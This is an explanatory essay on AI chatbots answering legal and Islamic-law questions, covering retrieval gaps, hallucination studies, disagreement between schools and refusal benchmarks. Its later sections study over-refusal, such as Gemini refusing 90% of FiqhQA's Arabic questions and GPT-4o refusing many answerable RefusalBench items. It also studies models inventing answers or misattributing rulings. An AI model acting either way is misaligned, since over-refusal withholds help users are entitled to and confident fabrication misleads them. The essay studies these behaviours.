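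STARA missed 69 laws in the department's tables, 24 of them on two questions: whether people may look only for part-time work and still receive benefits, and whether a state covers more non-profit employers than federal law requires. States word these rules differently, so the keyword filter sometimes removed the right provision before the model read it. Switching off the filter would avoid this but cost more.

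STARA also missed the rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because they appear in regulations or official policy, which the department counted but STARA did not search. An accurate answer about a state's statutes could therefore misstate its law. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from RegLab, the Stanford group behind STARA, lists federal regulations and all fifty state codes among the texts STARA can search, but no state regulations.

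An ordinary similarity search is much weaker evidence of absence, because we learn nothing about the thousands of passages it leaves out. Surani and colleagues tried using one to choose provisions for STARA to examine and found that it worked poorly when many were relevant. A religious chatbot has the same limitation if it retrieves a dozen passages and then says that the tradition has no ruling on a subject.

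The products' wording can make a failed search look like a finding about the law. In April 2026, UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026) compared Westlaw's AI survey tool with a new Lexis feature, Protégé Ask, by asking both for a fifty-state survey on the intentional infliction of emotional distress. For most states, Protégé Ask reported "no statutes or regulations identified". This may well be accurate, because American courts developed the right to sue for such distress mainly through their own decisions. But a reader could easily conclude that people in those states cannot sue.

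The two AI tools also disagreed about several states. For example, Protégé Ask had an entry for Mississippi, but Westlaw's AI tool did not. Westlaw's older survey tool, which uses human-made index tags instead of generative AI, returned results for all fifty states, probably because the tags cover more synonyms. The UNC Law Library warns that more results are not necessarily more relevant ones.

A defensible "no" would include the names of the texts the system searched, the date of the version it used, the test it applied to each provision, and whether it examined every provision or only those that passed a filter. A lawyer can verify and extend a claim such as "None of the sections of Utah's code in force today permits this, but regulations were not searched."

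### Products advertised as free of hallucination

Legal publishers began selling these systems with much stronger promises. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of these claims.

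They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing the results. The questions ranged from bar exam problems to recent changes in the law, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded each answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no citation for its main claims.

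| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, and most of their errors were subtler than inventing a case. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, as support for the opposite of what the Court decided. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case, so the citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed.

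Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. It argued that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its library of practical guides. That is a fair explanation for most of the incomplete answers, but not for the false ones. The researchers report that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Once they had access, they found that the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

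The company also disputed that result. *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (Artificial Lawyer, 2024) reports that the company's internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". The researchers had deliberately included difficult questions, so accuracy could be higher in ordinary use, but a vendor's internal test is weak evidence of how much higher. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw's product management, preferred the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. The distinction is useful, but it does not make the errors less serious. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real case with a false description may be more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice the error.

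LexisNexis publicised the study as a win over its rival. It also released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the test and said it promised real linked citations, "not perfection". The 2024 rates are therefore out of date, and they do not describe the survey tools that Afane and colleagues tested later, which may differ from what customers use now. When the LaborBench results appeared in March 2026, the new Protégé Ask survey was available only to law faculty.

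### Legal errors in newer systems

Legal AI has improved on ordinary research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, but not Westlaw or Lexis, on 200 questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. But scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving several jurisdictions. On the test's only fifty-state survey, one product timed out and another relied on an incomplete secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered it correctly but cited few authoritative sources.

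In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems by combining two search methods with four models, including GPT-5 and a small Llama model. They asked the systems 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code.

With the best combination, GPT-5 and a search that matches words, 8% of answers on the civil code and 20% on the GDPR contained at least one unsupported claim. With the worst, which used the Llama model, 48% of GDPR answers did. The length of the answers explains part of these rates. GPT-5's GDPR answers averaged about 18 claims, of which only 1.5% were unsupported. If errors occurred at random, the chance of at least one in 18 claims would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, close to the observed 20%.

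Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions from a legal expert. Many of these assumed a rule that does not exist. One such question in the original set was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. To reject the premise, a system has to conclude that a provision is absent. On the GDPR, all six systems made errors more often on these questions than on general research questions. GPT-5 with word matching had an error rate of 31% on them, compared with 16% on general research.

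The exact percentages may be unreliable. Any answer with a claim that contradicted the evidence should also count as having an unsupported claim, but in several cases the researchers reported more answers with contradictory claims than with unsupported ones.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agentic retrieval on 3,414 items on Chinese law. The benchmark classifies errors into 27 types, including omitting exceptions, confusing which source outranks another, and misreading search results. A judge model examined each agent's intermediate work as well as its final answer. The best of the 18 set-ups, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a method that alternates reasoning and searching, made at least one error in 89% of its runs.

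The 89% figure counts a single slip anywhere in the process, and the researchers kept a closed question only if six other models had failed it on all four attempts. It therefore does not show that 89% of answers were wrong, or that agents fail this often in practice. More importantly, on the questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct answers rested on work containing at least one error about the law. The average for each set-up ranged from 61% to 78%, so stronger models did not solve the problem.

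Better retrieval alone would not remove such errors. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave older models the statutes needed for each question, as a perfect search would. The share of false references to laws and precedents fell from 31% to 23% for OpenAI's o3 and from 18% to 5% for Claude 3 Opus. Across all the answers, 67% of references to precedents were false, compared with 15% of references to laws. The researchers had supplied only the laws.

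## Disagreement within a tradition

Even if a search finds every relevant text, a question may have more than one right answer. Suppose a Sunni Muslim man dies and leaves only his paternal grandfather and one full brother. Abu Hanifa held that the grandfather takes the whole estate, while most other jurists divide it equally between the two. A chatbot that replies "Under Islamic law, each takes half" reports a real ruling but misrepresents the tradition, because the family can't tell from the reply that another major school would give the brother nothing.

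### Settled disagreement, open dispute and error

The four main Sunni schools of law, Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, accept one another as valid. They have differed on many questions for centuries, and nobody expects a ruling to end these disagreements. A trained jurist can say which school holds which view.

The *Shulchan Aruch*, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, permits cooked rice and legumes at Passover. In the same paragraph (Orach Chaim 453:1), a gloss by the Polish rabbi Moses Isserles adds that Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, customarily forbid them. If retrieval software cut the paragraph just before the gloss, a chatbot could quote Karo exactly and still mislead an Ashkenazi family about its own custom.

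In an open dispute, the tradition's authorities have yet to decide. One example is the dispute over women deacons, which Magisterium AI presented as settled. A faithful answer would have called the question open and said who was considering it. Presenting the two sides as established schools between which a Catholic may choose would also have been wrong.

An answer is an error if no recognised authority holds it, as when ChatGPT advised washing the knees before prayer. It is also an error to credit a genuine ruling to the wrong school. *IslamicMMLU* lists this among the recurring mistakes in its test of 26 models. When a question named a particular school, some models gave another school's ruling.

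A compromise can also be an error. Averaging the two inheritance rulings, for example, would give the brother a quarter, which neither side teaches. Some jurists forbid music and others allow it, and Akbar and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini tended to call it permissible under certain conditions. Some scholars hold that view, but a user needs to know that others reject it.

Naming who holds a view makes an answer easier to check. "The brother inherits half" is right for some schools and wrong for another, but "Malik gives the brother half" is true regardless of which school the reader follows.

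### Dividing an estate between a grandfather and a brother

The inheritance dispute goes back to the first generation of Muslims. Imam and Shittu (2026), in *Revisiting the Complex Competition Between Grandfather and Collaterals in Islamic Law*, explain that no verse of the Qur'an addresses the case and that it did not arise in the Prophet's lifetime. His companions therefore had to work out an answer, and some dreaded the task. According to one report, the caliph Umar said that anyone in a hurry to reach hell should decide between a grandfather and brothers.

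Abu Bakr, the first caliph, gave the brothers nothing. Supporters of this view argue that a grandfather takes a dead father's place, and a father would exclude the brothers. They point to other rules that treat fathers and grandfathers alike, such as the ban on marrying a son's former wife, which also covers a grandson's. Abu Hanifa adopted this position.

Zayd ibn Thabit, another companion, let the brothers inherit alongside the grandfather. He compared the grandfather to a tree's trunk, the father to a branch and the brothers to twigs growing from it, because the grandfather and the brothers are both related to the dead man through the father. Supporters add that a grandfather lacks some of a father's powers. For example, a father excludes his own mother from inheriting, but a grandfather does not exclude her. Malik and al-Shafi'i accepted the brothers' claim, as did Ahmad ibn Hanbal in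 his best-known view.

On the majority view, if there are no heirs with fixed shares, the grandfather takes whichever is larger, a third of the estate or an equal share with the brothers. With n full brothers and no sisters, his fraction is:

grandfather's share = max(1/3, 1/(n + 1))

With one brother, the grandfather's share is the larger of a third and an equal share, so each man takes half. If the estate is $90,000, each receives $45,000, whereas on Abu Hanifa's view the grandfather receives all $90,000. With three brothers, an equal share would be a quarter, so the grandfather takes a third and the brothers divide the rest.

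A report in the early collection of Ibn Abi Shaybah, number 31232 on HadithWeb, confirms the calculation. In it, Zayd and two other companions, Ali and Abdullah ibn Mas'ud, give half each to a grandfather and one full brother, and a third to a grandfather who inherits with two full brothers.

Other heirs would change the figures. If the man also left a widow but no children, she would take a quarter. The grandfather would then receive the remaining three-quarters ($67,500) on Abu Hanifa's view and three-eighths ($33,750) on the majority view.

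Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator handles the dispute well. Abbas and colleagues programmed it to recognise certain disputed cases, including a grandfather who competes with siblings. In these cases it flags the difference between the schools and returns parallel distributions, such as one labelled Hanafi and another labelled the majority opinion. For this family, the output should therefore include both the $90,000 and the $45,000 results. Abbas and colleagues caution that the calculator may cover only selected schools or disputed cases.

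The same system's zakat calculator decides a disputed question for the user by always applying the lower of the gold and silver thresholds, following the scholarly view that this benefits the poor. At the example prices given earlier, someone with $5,000 would owe $125 under this rule but nothing under the gold threshold of $8,500. The calculator reports the threshold, but Abbas and colleagues don't describe a separate result for people who follow the gold threshold.

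### Choosing which answer to give

An operator can have a chatbot answer according to the user's school, list the recognised positions or give the majority view. The table shows what the chatbot would tell the family under each policy.

| Policy | Hanafi user | Maliki user | User who doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by school | Grandfather takes all | Half each | No answer without a further question or a default |
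| List the positions | Both, with their holders | Both, with their holders | Both, with their holders |
| Give the majority view | Half each | Half each | Half each |

Answering by school is closest to how jurists work, since they usually train in one school and answer within it. Users get one usable answer that fits the other rules they follow. But jurists within a school may disagree. Abu Hanifa's two leading students, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, sided with the majority on the grandfather, and one view within the Hanbali school sides with Abu Hanifa. Users could also choose whichever school gives the result they want. In this family, the grandfather would gain $45,000 by telling the chatbot that the dead man was Hanafi.

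Many people do not know which school applies to them. For an inheritance question, a chatbot would do better to ask where the family will divide the estate, which people are more likely to know. Imam and Shittu associate Nigeria with the Maliki school, Indonesia with the Shafi'i and Pakistan with the Hanafi, but guessing a user's school from their country would often fail for migrants. The guess could also be wrong about the law. Imam and Shittu state that in countries with an official Hanafi school, the grandfather excludes the brothers, and they name Egypt as Hanafi, but Egypt's 1943 inheritance law lets brothers share with the grandfather.

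Listing the positions requires no information about the user and gives the most accurate picture of the tradition. But the family still has to divide the money, and they won't know from a list which position to follow. A long list can also make an eccentric opinion look as important as the teaching of a whole school, and each added position is another chance for the model to make a mistake.

Giving the majority view keeps the answer short and the same for everyone. This approach suits a user who wants to know what most jurists think, provided the chatbot labels the answer as the majority view and not "the Islamic ruling". Otherwise Hanafis would receive a ruling that Abu Hanifa rejected. Their school is usually considered the largest by number of followers, so a view held by most schools may not be held by most Muslims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues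 that AI developers should state whose judgments define success when people disagree.

Sometimes a tradition has no majority view. Malik and Abu Hanifa held that Muslims should not perform a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, because the Prophet's prayer for the absent Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, was a privilege unique to him. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal approved of the prayer, replying that a claim of special privilege needs evidence. A chatbot told to give the majority view would have to choose a side or disregard that instruction.

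*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) cites Malaysian scholars who recommend that an AI system either name the school it follows or draw its answer from several. Combining the two would suit most users. If the user's school is known, the chatbot can give that school's answer first and add that others differ. Otherwise, it can list the main positions and who holds them, then ask for the information needed to choose between them.

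### How well models know each school

To answer by school or list the positions, a model has to know what each school teaches. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues built the FiqhQA benchmark to test this in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025). They took rulings, mostly on worship, from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the schools' positions by topic. GPT-4o turned the rulings into Arabic questions and answers and translated them into English, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 120 questions, each with an answer for each of four schools in two languages, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

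The researchers tested six models without retrieval. GPT-4o graded each answer against the reference as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three strongest models.

| Model and language | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 | 41 |
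| Fanar 9B, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| Fanar 9B, Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 | 28 |

In English, GPT-4o answered about 67 of the 120 Hanafi questions fully correctly, but only about 44 of the Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues speculate that its training data contained more Hanafi material, because websites such as IslamQA.org hold a lot of it, but they did not examine the data. They also write that Gemini showed no such disparity, although in their figures it scored 16 points higher on Hanafi questions than on Maliki ones.

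The answer key may explain part of the gap. The team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where it noticed inconsistencies or omissions. If this made the Hanafi answers more accurate than the others, models would lose fewer marks on them because of errors in the key. This can't explain the whole gap, because in English, Fanar scored no higher on the Hanafi school than on the others.

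All six models did worse in Arabic, the language of the original rulings, than in English. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell from 46% to 28%, but its share of wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%, so most of the drop came from an increase in answers graded as partly correct. GPT-4o was also the grader, and an answer could receive that grade for adding relevant information that the reference lacked, so some of these answers may have been perfectly good. The grades also matched those of human annotators less closely in Arabic than in English.

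FiqhQA includes questions on which the schools agree, and the published scores do not separate these from disputed ones. A model could get the agreed questions right without being able to tell the schools apart. *IslamicMMLU* criticises the benchmark as potentially circular because a single model generated its answers. The criticism is partly fair, since GPT-4o wrote the pairs, was tested on them and graded the results, but the rulings came from the encyclopedia.

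GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer results do not show a general Hanafi advantage. On *IslamicMMLU*'s multiple-choice questions, which come from a different legal encyclopedia, GPT-4o scored 75.9% on Hanafi rulings, 76.9% on Maliki and 83.7% on Hanbali. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 87% and 92% on each of the four schools. These scores suggest that the gap between Hanafi and Maliki depends on the test as well as the model. They don't show how much models have improved since FiqhQA, because choosing a ruling from four options is easier than stating it unaided.

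Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models on open questions about seven schools of Islamic law, including Shia ones, and the best model was correct 67.65% of the time. But only five of the 718 questions require a comparison across schools, and the published example contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, who both belonged to the Hanafi school. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on how well models explain disagreements.

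*IslamicMMLU* also measures which school a model follows when the user names none. In 800 questions, all four options are valid and each belongs to a different school. One question is whether a previously married woman may marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option allows it and the other three do not. Gemini 3 Flash spread its choices almost evenly across the schools, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. Arabic-focused models chose the Hanafi option 32% to 33% of the time.

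These preferences are uncertain. *IslamicMMLU* reports that only Claude Opus 4.5's choices differed significantly from an even split after correction for testing many models. But GPT-5.1's preference for Hanbali rulings would be far too strong to be chance if it answered all 800 questions. It is also doubtful that the Hanafi preference arises, as suggested, because the school predominates in training data from the Gulf, since Imam and Shittu associate Saudi Arabia and Qatar with the Hanbali school.

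Splitting answers evenly among the schools would not make a chatbot faithful either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes three approaches that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024: presenting a range of reasonable answers, adopting a perspective on request, and reproducing the distribution of views in a population. A model that picks each school a quarter of the time does something like the third. A Maliki user would still get another school's ruling three times out of four, with nothing to show which school it came from.

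### What single-answer benchmarks leave out

IslamicFaithQA, the benchmark on which agentic retrieval raised scores, is meant to contain only questions with one right answer. Bhatia and colleagues chose such questions so that a grader could apply a single short reference answer consistently. They acknowledge that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools, and leave disputed cases to future work.

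As a result, a high score doesn't show how well a model handles disagreement. A model could get full marks while always presenting one school's view as the whole of Islamic law, and carefully naming the schools would earn it no extra credit. The benchmark may also still contain some disputed questions, since inheritance and jurisprudence are its two largest categories. If it included the grandfather's case with "half each" as the reference answer, a grader would mark Abu Hanifa's ruling wrong.

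Abbas and colleagues told their grader to reject any answer containing information that contradicts the reference. A complete answer giving both distributions would therefore probably be marked incorrect, even though they designed their calculator to show both.

The same instruction applied to another of their tests, FatwaQA, which comes from *SAHM*, a benchmark of Islamic finance (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Elbadry and colleagues collected fatwas from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries, so the 2,000 test questions may well include some on which jurists differ. Yet each question has a single reference answer, and the benchmark's own grading rules reward agreement with its ruling. The reference answers also don't show whose opinion each one gives, because Elbadry and colleagues removed scholars' names when they shortened the fatwas.

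A better answer key would list every recognised position and who holds it. In the inheritance case of the grandfather and brother, the required points would be Abu Hanifa's ruling, the majority's ruling and the fact that they conflict. A reply that said only "half each" would score 1/3 for completeness, and one that attributed that ruling to Abu Hanifa would also lose marks for correctness. Experts would have to decide which minority opinions to include, and they may disagree.

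## Refusing to answer when the texts are silent

A chatbot that searched the Qur'an for how a grandfather and a brother share an inheritance would find nothing, because no verse addresses the case. If it replied "I don't know", the family asking might conclude that Islamic law has no answer, although jurists have given answers since the seventh century. The family might also rephrase the question, look for a scholar or give up. To choose sensibly, they need to know why the chatbot found no answer.

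### Five situations behind "I don't know"

| Situation | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure | The search finds the right legal text, but the model can't settle on one reading | Quote the passage, say that its meaning is uncertain and suggest whom to ask |
| The search missed the passage | New York's cloakroom exemption is in the corpus but not among the results | Search again, then report only that the search found nothing |
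| The corpus is silent | The magisterium has never ruled on the symbolism of fire in Matthew 3:11 | Say so and name the texts searched |
| The corpus leaves the matter to a qualified person | Vatican guidance lets priests discern when to bless people in a same-sex relationship | Explain who decides and on what grounds |
| The question is out of scope | A user asks a tax chatbot for a recipe | Say what the service covers and, if possible, where else to look |

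The Vatican guidance answers the question about blessings by saying that the priest decides. Magisterium AI was therefore wrong to reply "no" in 2024, and "I don't know" would also have been wrong.

When a model receives passages that don't contain the answer, it is hard to tell whether the search missed the right passage or the corpus has none. Bhatia and colleagues found 24 questions that a model declined after a single search but answered correctly with agentic retrieval, which let it search repeatedly. A system needs something like STARA's provision-by-provision check before it can report that a whole corpus is silent. After an ordinary search, it can report only that it didn't find a passage that answers the question.

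### The argument for refusing and its objections

The case for refusing when the corpus is silent has two premises:

1. A representative may attribute to its principal (the person or body it speaks for) only what the principal endorses.
2. Silence is not endorsement.

A representative who extends the principal's statements to a new matter and presents the result as the principal's view therefore misrepresents the principal. Suppose a minister supported a tax on alcohol but has said nothing about a similar tax proposed for sugar. A press officer who infers that the minister supports the sugar tax, and announces this as the minister's position, has misrepresented the minister even if the guess is right.

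The press officer could still truthfully say that the minister has not commented on sugar but supported the tax on alcohol. Likewise, a chatbot can report the nearest rule, or even offer its own inference, as long as it doesn't attribute that inference to the tradition.

One objection is that a tradition can endorse a conclusion it has never stated, because it also has accepted methods for reaching new answers. In Islamic law, a jurist who reasons by analogy (*qiyas*) identifies the reason for a ruling in a text and applies the ruling to a new case where the same reason holds. Analogy is one tool of *ijtihad*, a qualified jurist's independent reasoning from the sources. In one question, Elmahjub and colleagues ask models to apply the rule about selling what one does not own to someone who sells a car before buying it. A chatbot would misstate Islamic law if it called the law silent on this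 sale, even though medieval jurists didn't write about cars.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about the common law. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether a man who had murdered his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court ruled against him because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that principles like this were already part of the law, so the judges had applied existing law. H. L. A. Hart held that judges make new law when the rules run out. If Hart was right, a chatbot asked in 1888 whether the grandson could inherit should have said that the law was unsettled. On Dworkin's view, that reply would have left out a legal principle that the court went on to apply.

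The second premise is also open to doubt, because some traditions have rules for interpreting silence. In most modern legal systems, conduct that no law prohibits is not a crime. Many Muslim jurists presume that ordinary things are permitted unless a text forbids them, but require textual support for acts of worship. On that approach, if the texts are silent, a new kind of food is permitted but a new ritual prayer is not. A chatbot that refused to answer questions about either would withhold answers that the tradition gives.

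These objections show that a chatbot shouldn't always refuse when no text addresses the question, but not that it may apply the tradition's methods itself and present the result as the tradition's answer.

### Who may extend a tradition

Islamic authorities generally reserve ijtihad (independent legal reasoning) for qualified people. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state fatwa office, warns that AI cannot distinguish true content from false. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet AI-generated religious content. Taken literally, this would rule out any chatbot that composes answers on the spot, since nobody vets its answers before users read them.

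Some traditional requirements concern character as well as knowledge. Elmahjub and colleagues cite the medieval scholar Ibn Abd al-Barr, who required moral integrity of anyone giving fatwas. Atif and colleagues point out that ijtihad literally means striving to the utmost, and that a hadith promises a reward even to a jurist who errs after a sincere effort. Someone who takes these requirements seriously would object to machine-made rulings even if the machine never made a mistake.

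Models may be better at the reasoning reserved for jurists than at stating the rules exactly. Without worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a ruling in 83% of 63 questions on IslamicLegalBench, but correctly listed the conditions of a contract or other legal act in only 44% of 34 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 10 of 12 questions on analogy right without worked examples and 7 with them, so this small set is weak evidence of how reliable it is.

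The schools also disagree about the methods. The Zahiri school, which IslamicLegalBench covers, rejects reasoning by analogy, so an answer that a model reached by analogy would misrepresent that school even if every step was sound.

A chatbot can avoid most of these problems by reporting how qualified people have already extended a rule, as in a published fatwa or a court decision. If it finds no such extension, it can give the nearest rule and say that it found no jurist who had applied the rule to the user's case. This would still help people without access to a scholar, and they would be less likely to mistake a chatbot's inference for a ruling.

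### FiqhQA's refusal experiment

Muslim jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues quote it in their FiqhQA study, which tested whether models would refuse to answer when unsure. They used a tenth of the benchmark, 48 questions in Arabic and 48 in English, with 12 in each language for each of the four Sunni schools.

The study tested two prompts. The basic one told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest suspicion that it might not know the answer, "or you will go to jail". The strict one added that the person asking would be imprisoned and fined for any mistake. The table gives the study's percentages for its three strongest models.

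| Language and prompt | Model | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, basic | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| English, basic | GPT-4o | 0 | 56 | 45 |
| English, basic | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| English, basic | Fanar 9B | 25 | not stated | 48 |
| Arabic, strict | GPT-4o | 38 | not stated | 30 |
| English, strict | Fanar 9B | 4 | 42 | 54 |

Atif and colleagues call Gemini's behaviour in Arabic a more reliable strategy, but Gemini answered only about five of the 48 questions. Even a model that was wrong 30% of the time would have about a 17% chance of getting all five right. The percentages also can't be exact, since one wrong answer out of 48 would be 2%, and Gemini's English figures add up to 105%.

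Gemini also withheld many useful answers. In the main experiment, without the warnings, it answered 26% of the Arabic questions fully correctly and another 51% partly correctly. The warnings didn't always make models more careful. In English, Fanar refused 25% of questions under the basic prompt but only 4% under the strict one.

The experiment tests only the first of the five situations, in which the model is unsure. Every question has an answer in the encyclopedia the researchers used to build the benchmark, so the results don't show what a model would do if the tradition had no answer. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

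### Newer models and unanswerable questions

More recent models still rarely refuse questions about Islamic law. On IslamicLegalBench, GPT-5 refused 0.09% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3.66%, although each answered only about two-thirds of them fully correctly.

Claude's refusals were at least concentrated where it was weak. Claude refused to answer 27% of questions about whether the author of a legal work had cited another jurist and, if so, whom. It got 35% of them right and hallucinated on 24%. GPT-5 refused 1%, got 47% right and hallucinated on 41%. With one point for each correct answer, Claude scores higher than GPT-5 if each hallucination loses more than about 0.7 points.

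*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse general-knowledge questions when the passages they are given don't support an answer. It alters questions or passages to introduce six kinds of defect, including contradictions, missing facts and false premises, and asks models to name the defect when they refuse. On questions with one passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused. But it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered, and it often gave the wrong reason.

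The same model refused nothing in FiqhQA's basic English test, so how often it refuses depends heavily on the task and the prompt. An operator can't rely on refusal rates from someone else's test. In RefusalBench's tests with several passages, no model both refused when necessary and named the right defect more than 47.4% of the time.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 multi-step questions in which one step has no answer. For example, a question might ask which river runs through the birthplace of someone whose birthplace is unknown. The models could search Wikipedia up to eight times. The best model, a large Qwen3.5, declined for the right reason 42.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 25.2% of the time and made up an answer 72.7% of the time.

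Searching usually made models worse at refusing correctly. Depending on the model, it turned 20% to 67% of correct refusals into other outcomes, and only 4% to 17% of failures into correct refusals. *Sufficient Context* (2024) had found that models refuse less often when given retrieved passages, even insufficient ones. A passage on the right subject seems to encourage a model to answer. This is a serious drawback of retrieval for a church or a government, because the search nearly always returns something on the subject.

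Xie and colleagues did not instruct the models to refuse and turned off their extended reasoning, so a well-designed service should do better. The main difficulty was getting the models to refuse at all. When they did, they gave the right reason at least 85% of the time. But the questions drew on general knowledge, and a religious or legal corpus may be harder, since a model would also have to recognise when a text leaves the decision to someone else.

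### The cost of a wrong answer

Whether a model refuses too much or too little depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is:

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ

This is above zero, and so better than refusing, only when:

c > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, λ is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such thresholds in test instructions. It pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, although the formula gives 3. It also lists well-known benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". On those, λ is effectively 0, so a model gains by guessing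 whenever it has any chance of being right.

The next table applies the formula to Gemini's Arabic result on FiqhQA and to three models' Arabic results on IslamicFaithQA, as Bhatia and colleagues report them. Scores are points per 100 questions.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, FiqhQA | 9 | 1 | 90 | 8 | 0 |
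| Fanar-2-27B, IslamicFaithQA | 48.2 | 21.5 | 30.3 | 26.7 | −145.3 |
| ALLaM-7B, IslamicFaithQA | 42.7 | 52.9 | 4.4 | −10.2 | −433.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, IslamicFaithQA | 6.5 | 3.1 | 90.4 | 3.4 | −21.4 |
| Any model that refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 9, Gemini's cautious result scores exactly the same as refusing every question, but this tie depends on a single answer. If Gemini gave five right answers out of 48 and no wrong ones, it would score about 10, and if one of the five was wrong, about −10.

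ALLaM answered more than six times as many questions correctly as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but it gave so many wrong answers that it scores lower even at λ = 1. At λ = 9, all 22 models that Bhatia and colleagues list score below zero in both languages.

Today's strongest models have the same problem on hard questions. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is equivalent to λ = 1. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and scored 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. At λ = 9 it would score −130. A model can therefore have high accuracy and still give too many wrong answers for a subject where mistakes are serious. These tests are much harder than most questions that people ask a chatbot, however, so the scores don't justify shutting a service down.

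Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does little to make it abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put penalties of up to 100 points in the prompt and found that models still answered almost everything. The researchers then discarded any answer whose stated confidence was below the formula's threshold. On very difficult exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models they list, but none rose above zero. The models were overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, and its stated confidence was typically about 50 percentage points away from its accuracy.

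Training may improve this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rewarding a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. The reward is v − (p − v)², where p is the model's stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but −0.01 at 10%. The operator can then set a confidence threshold to suit the subject.

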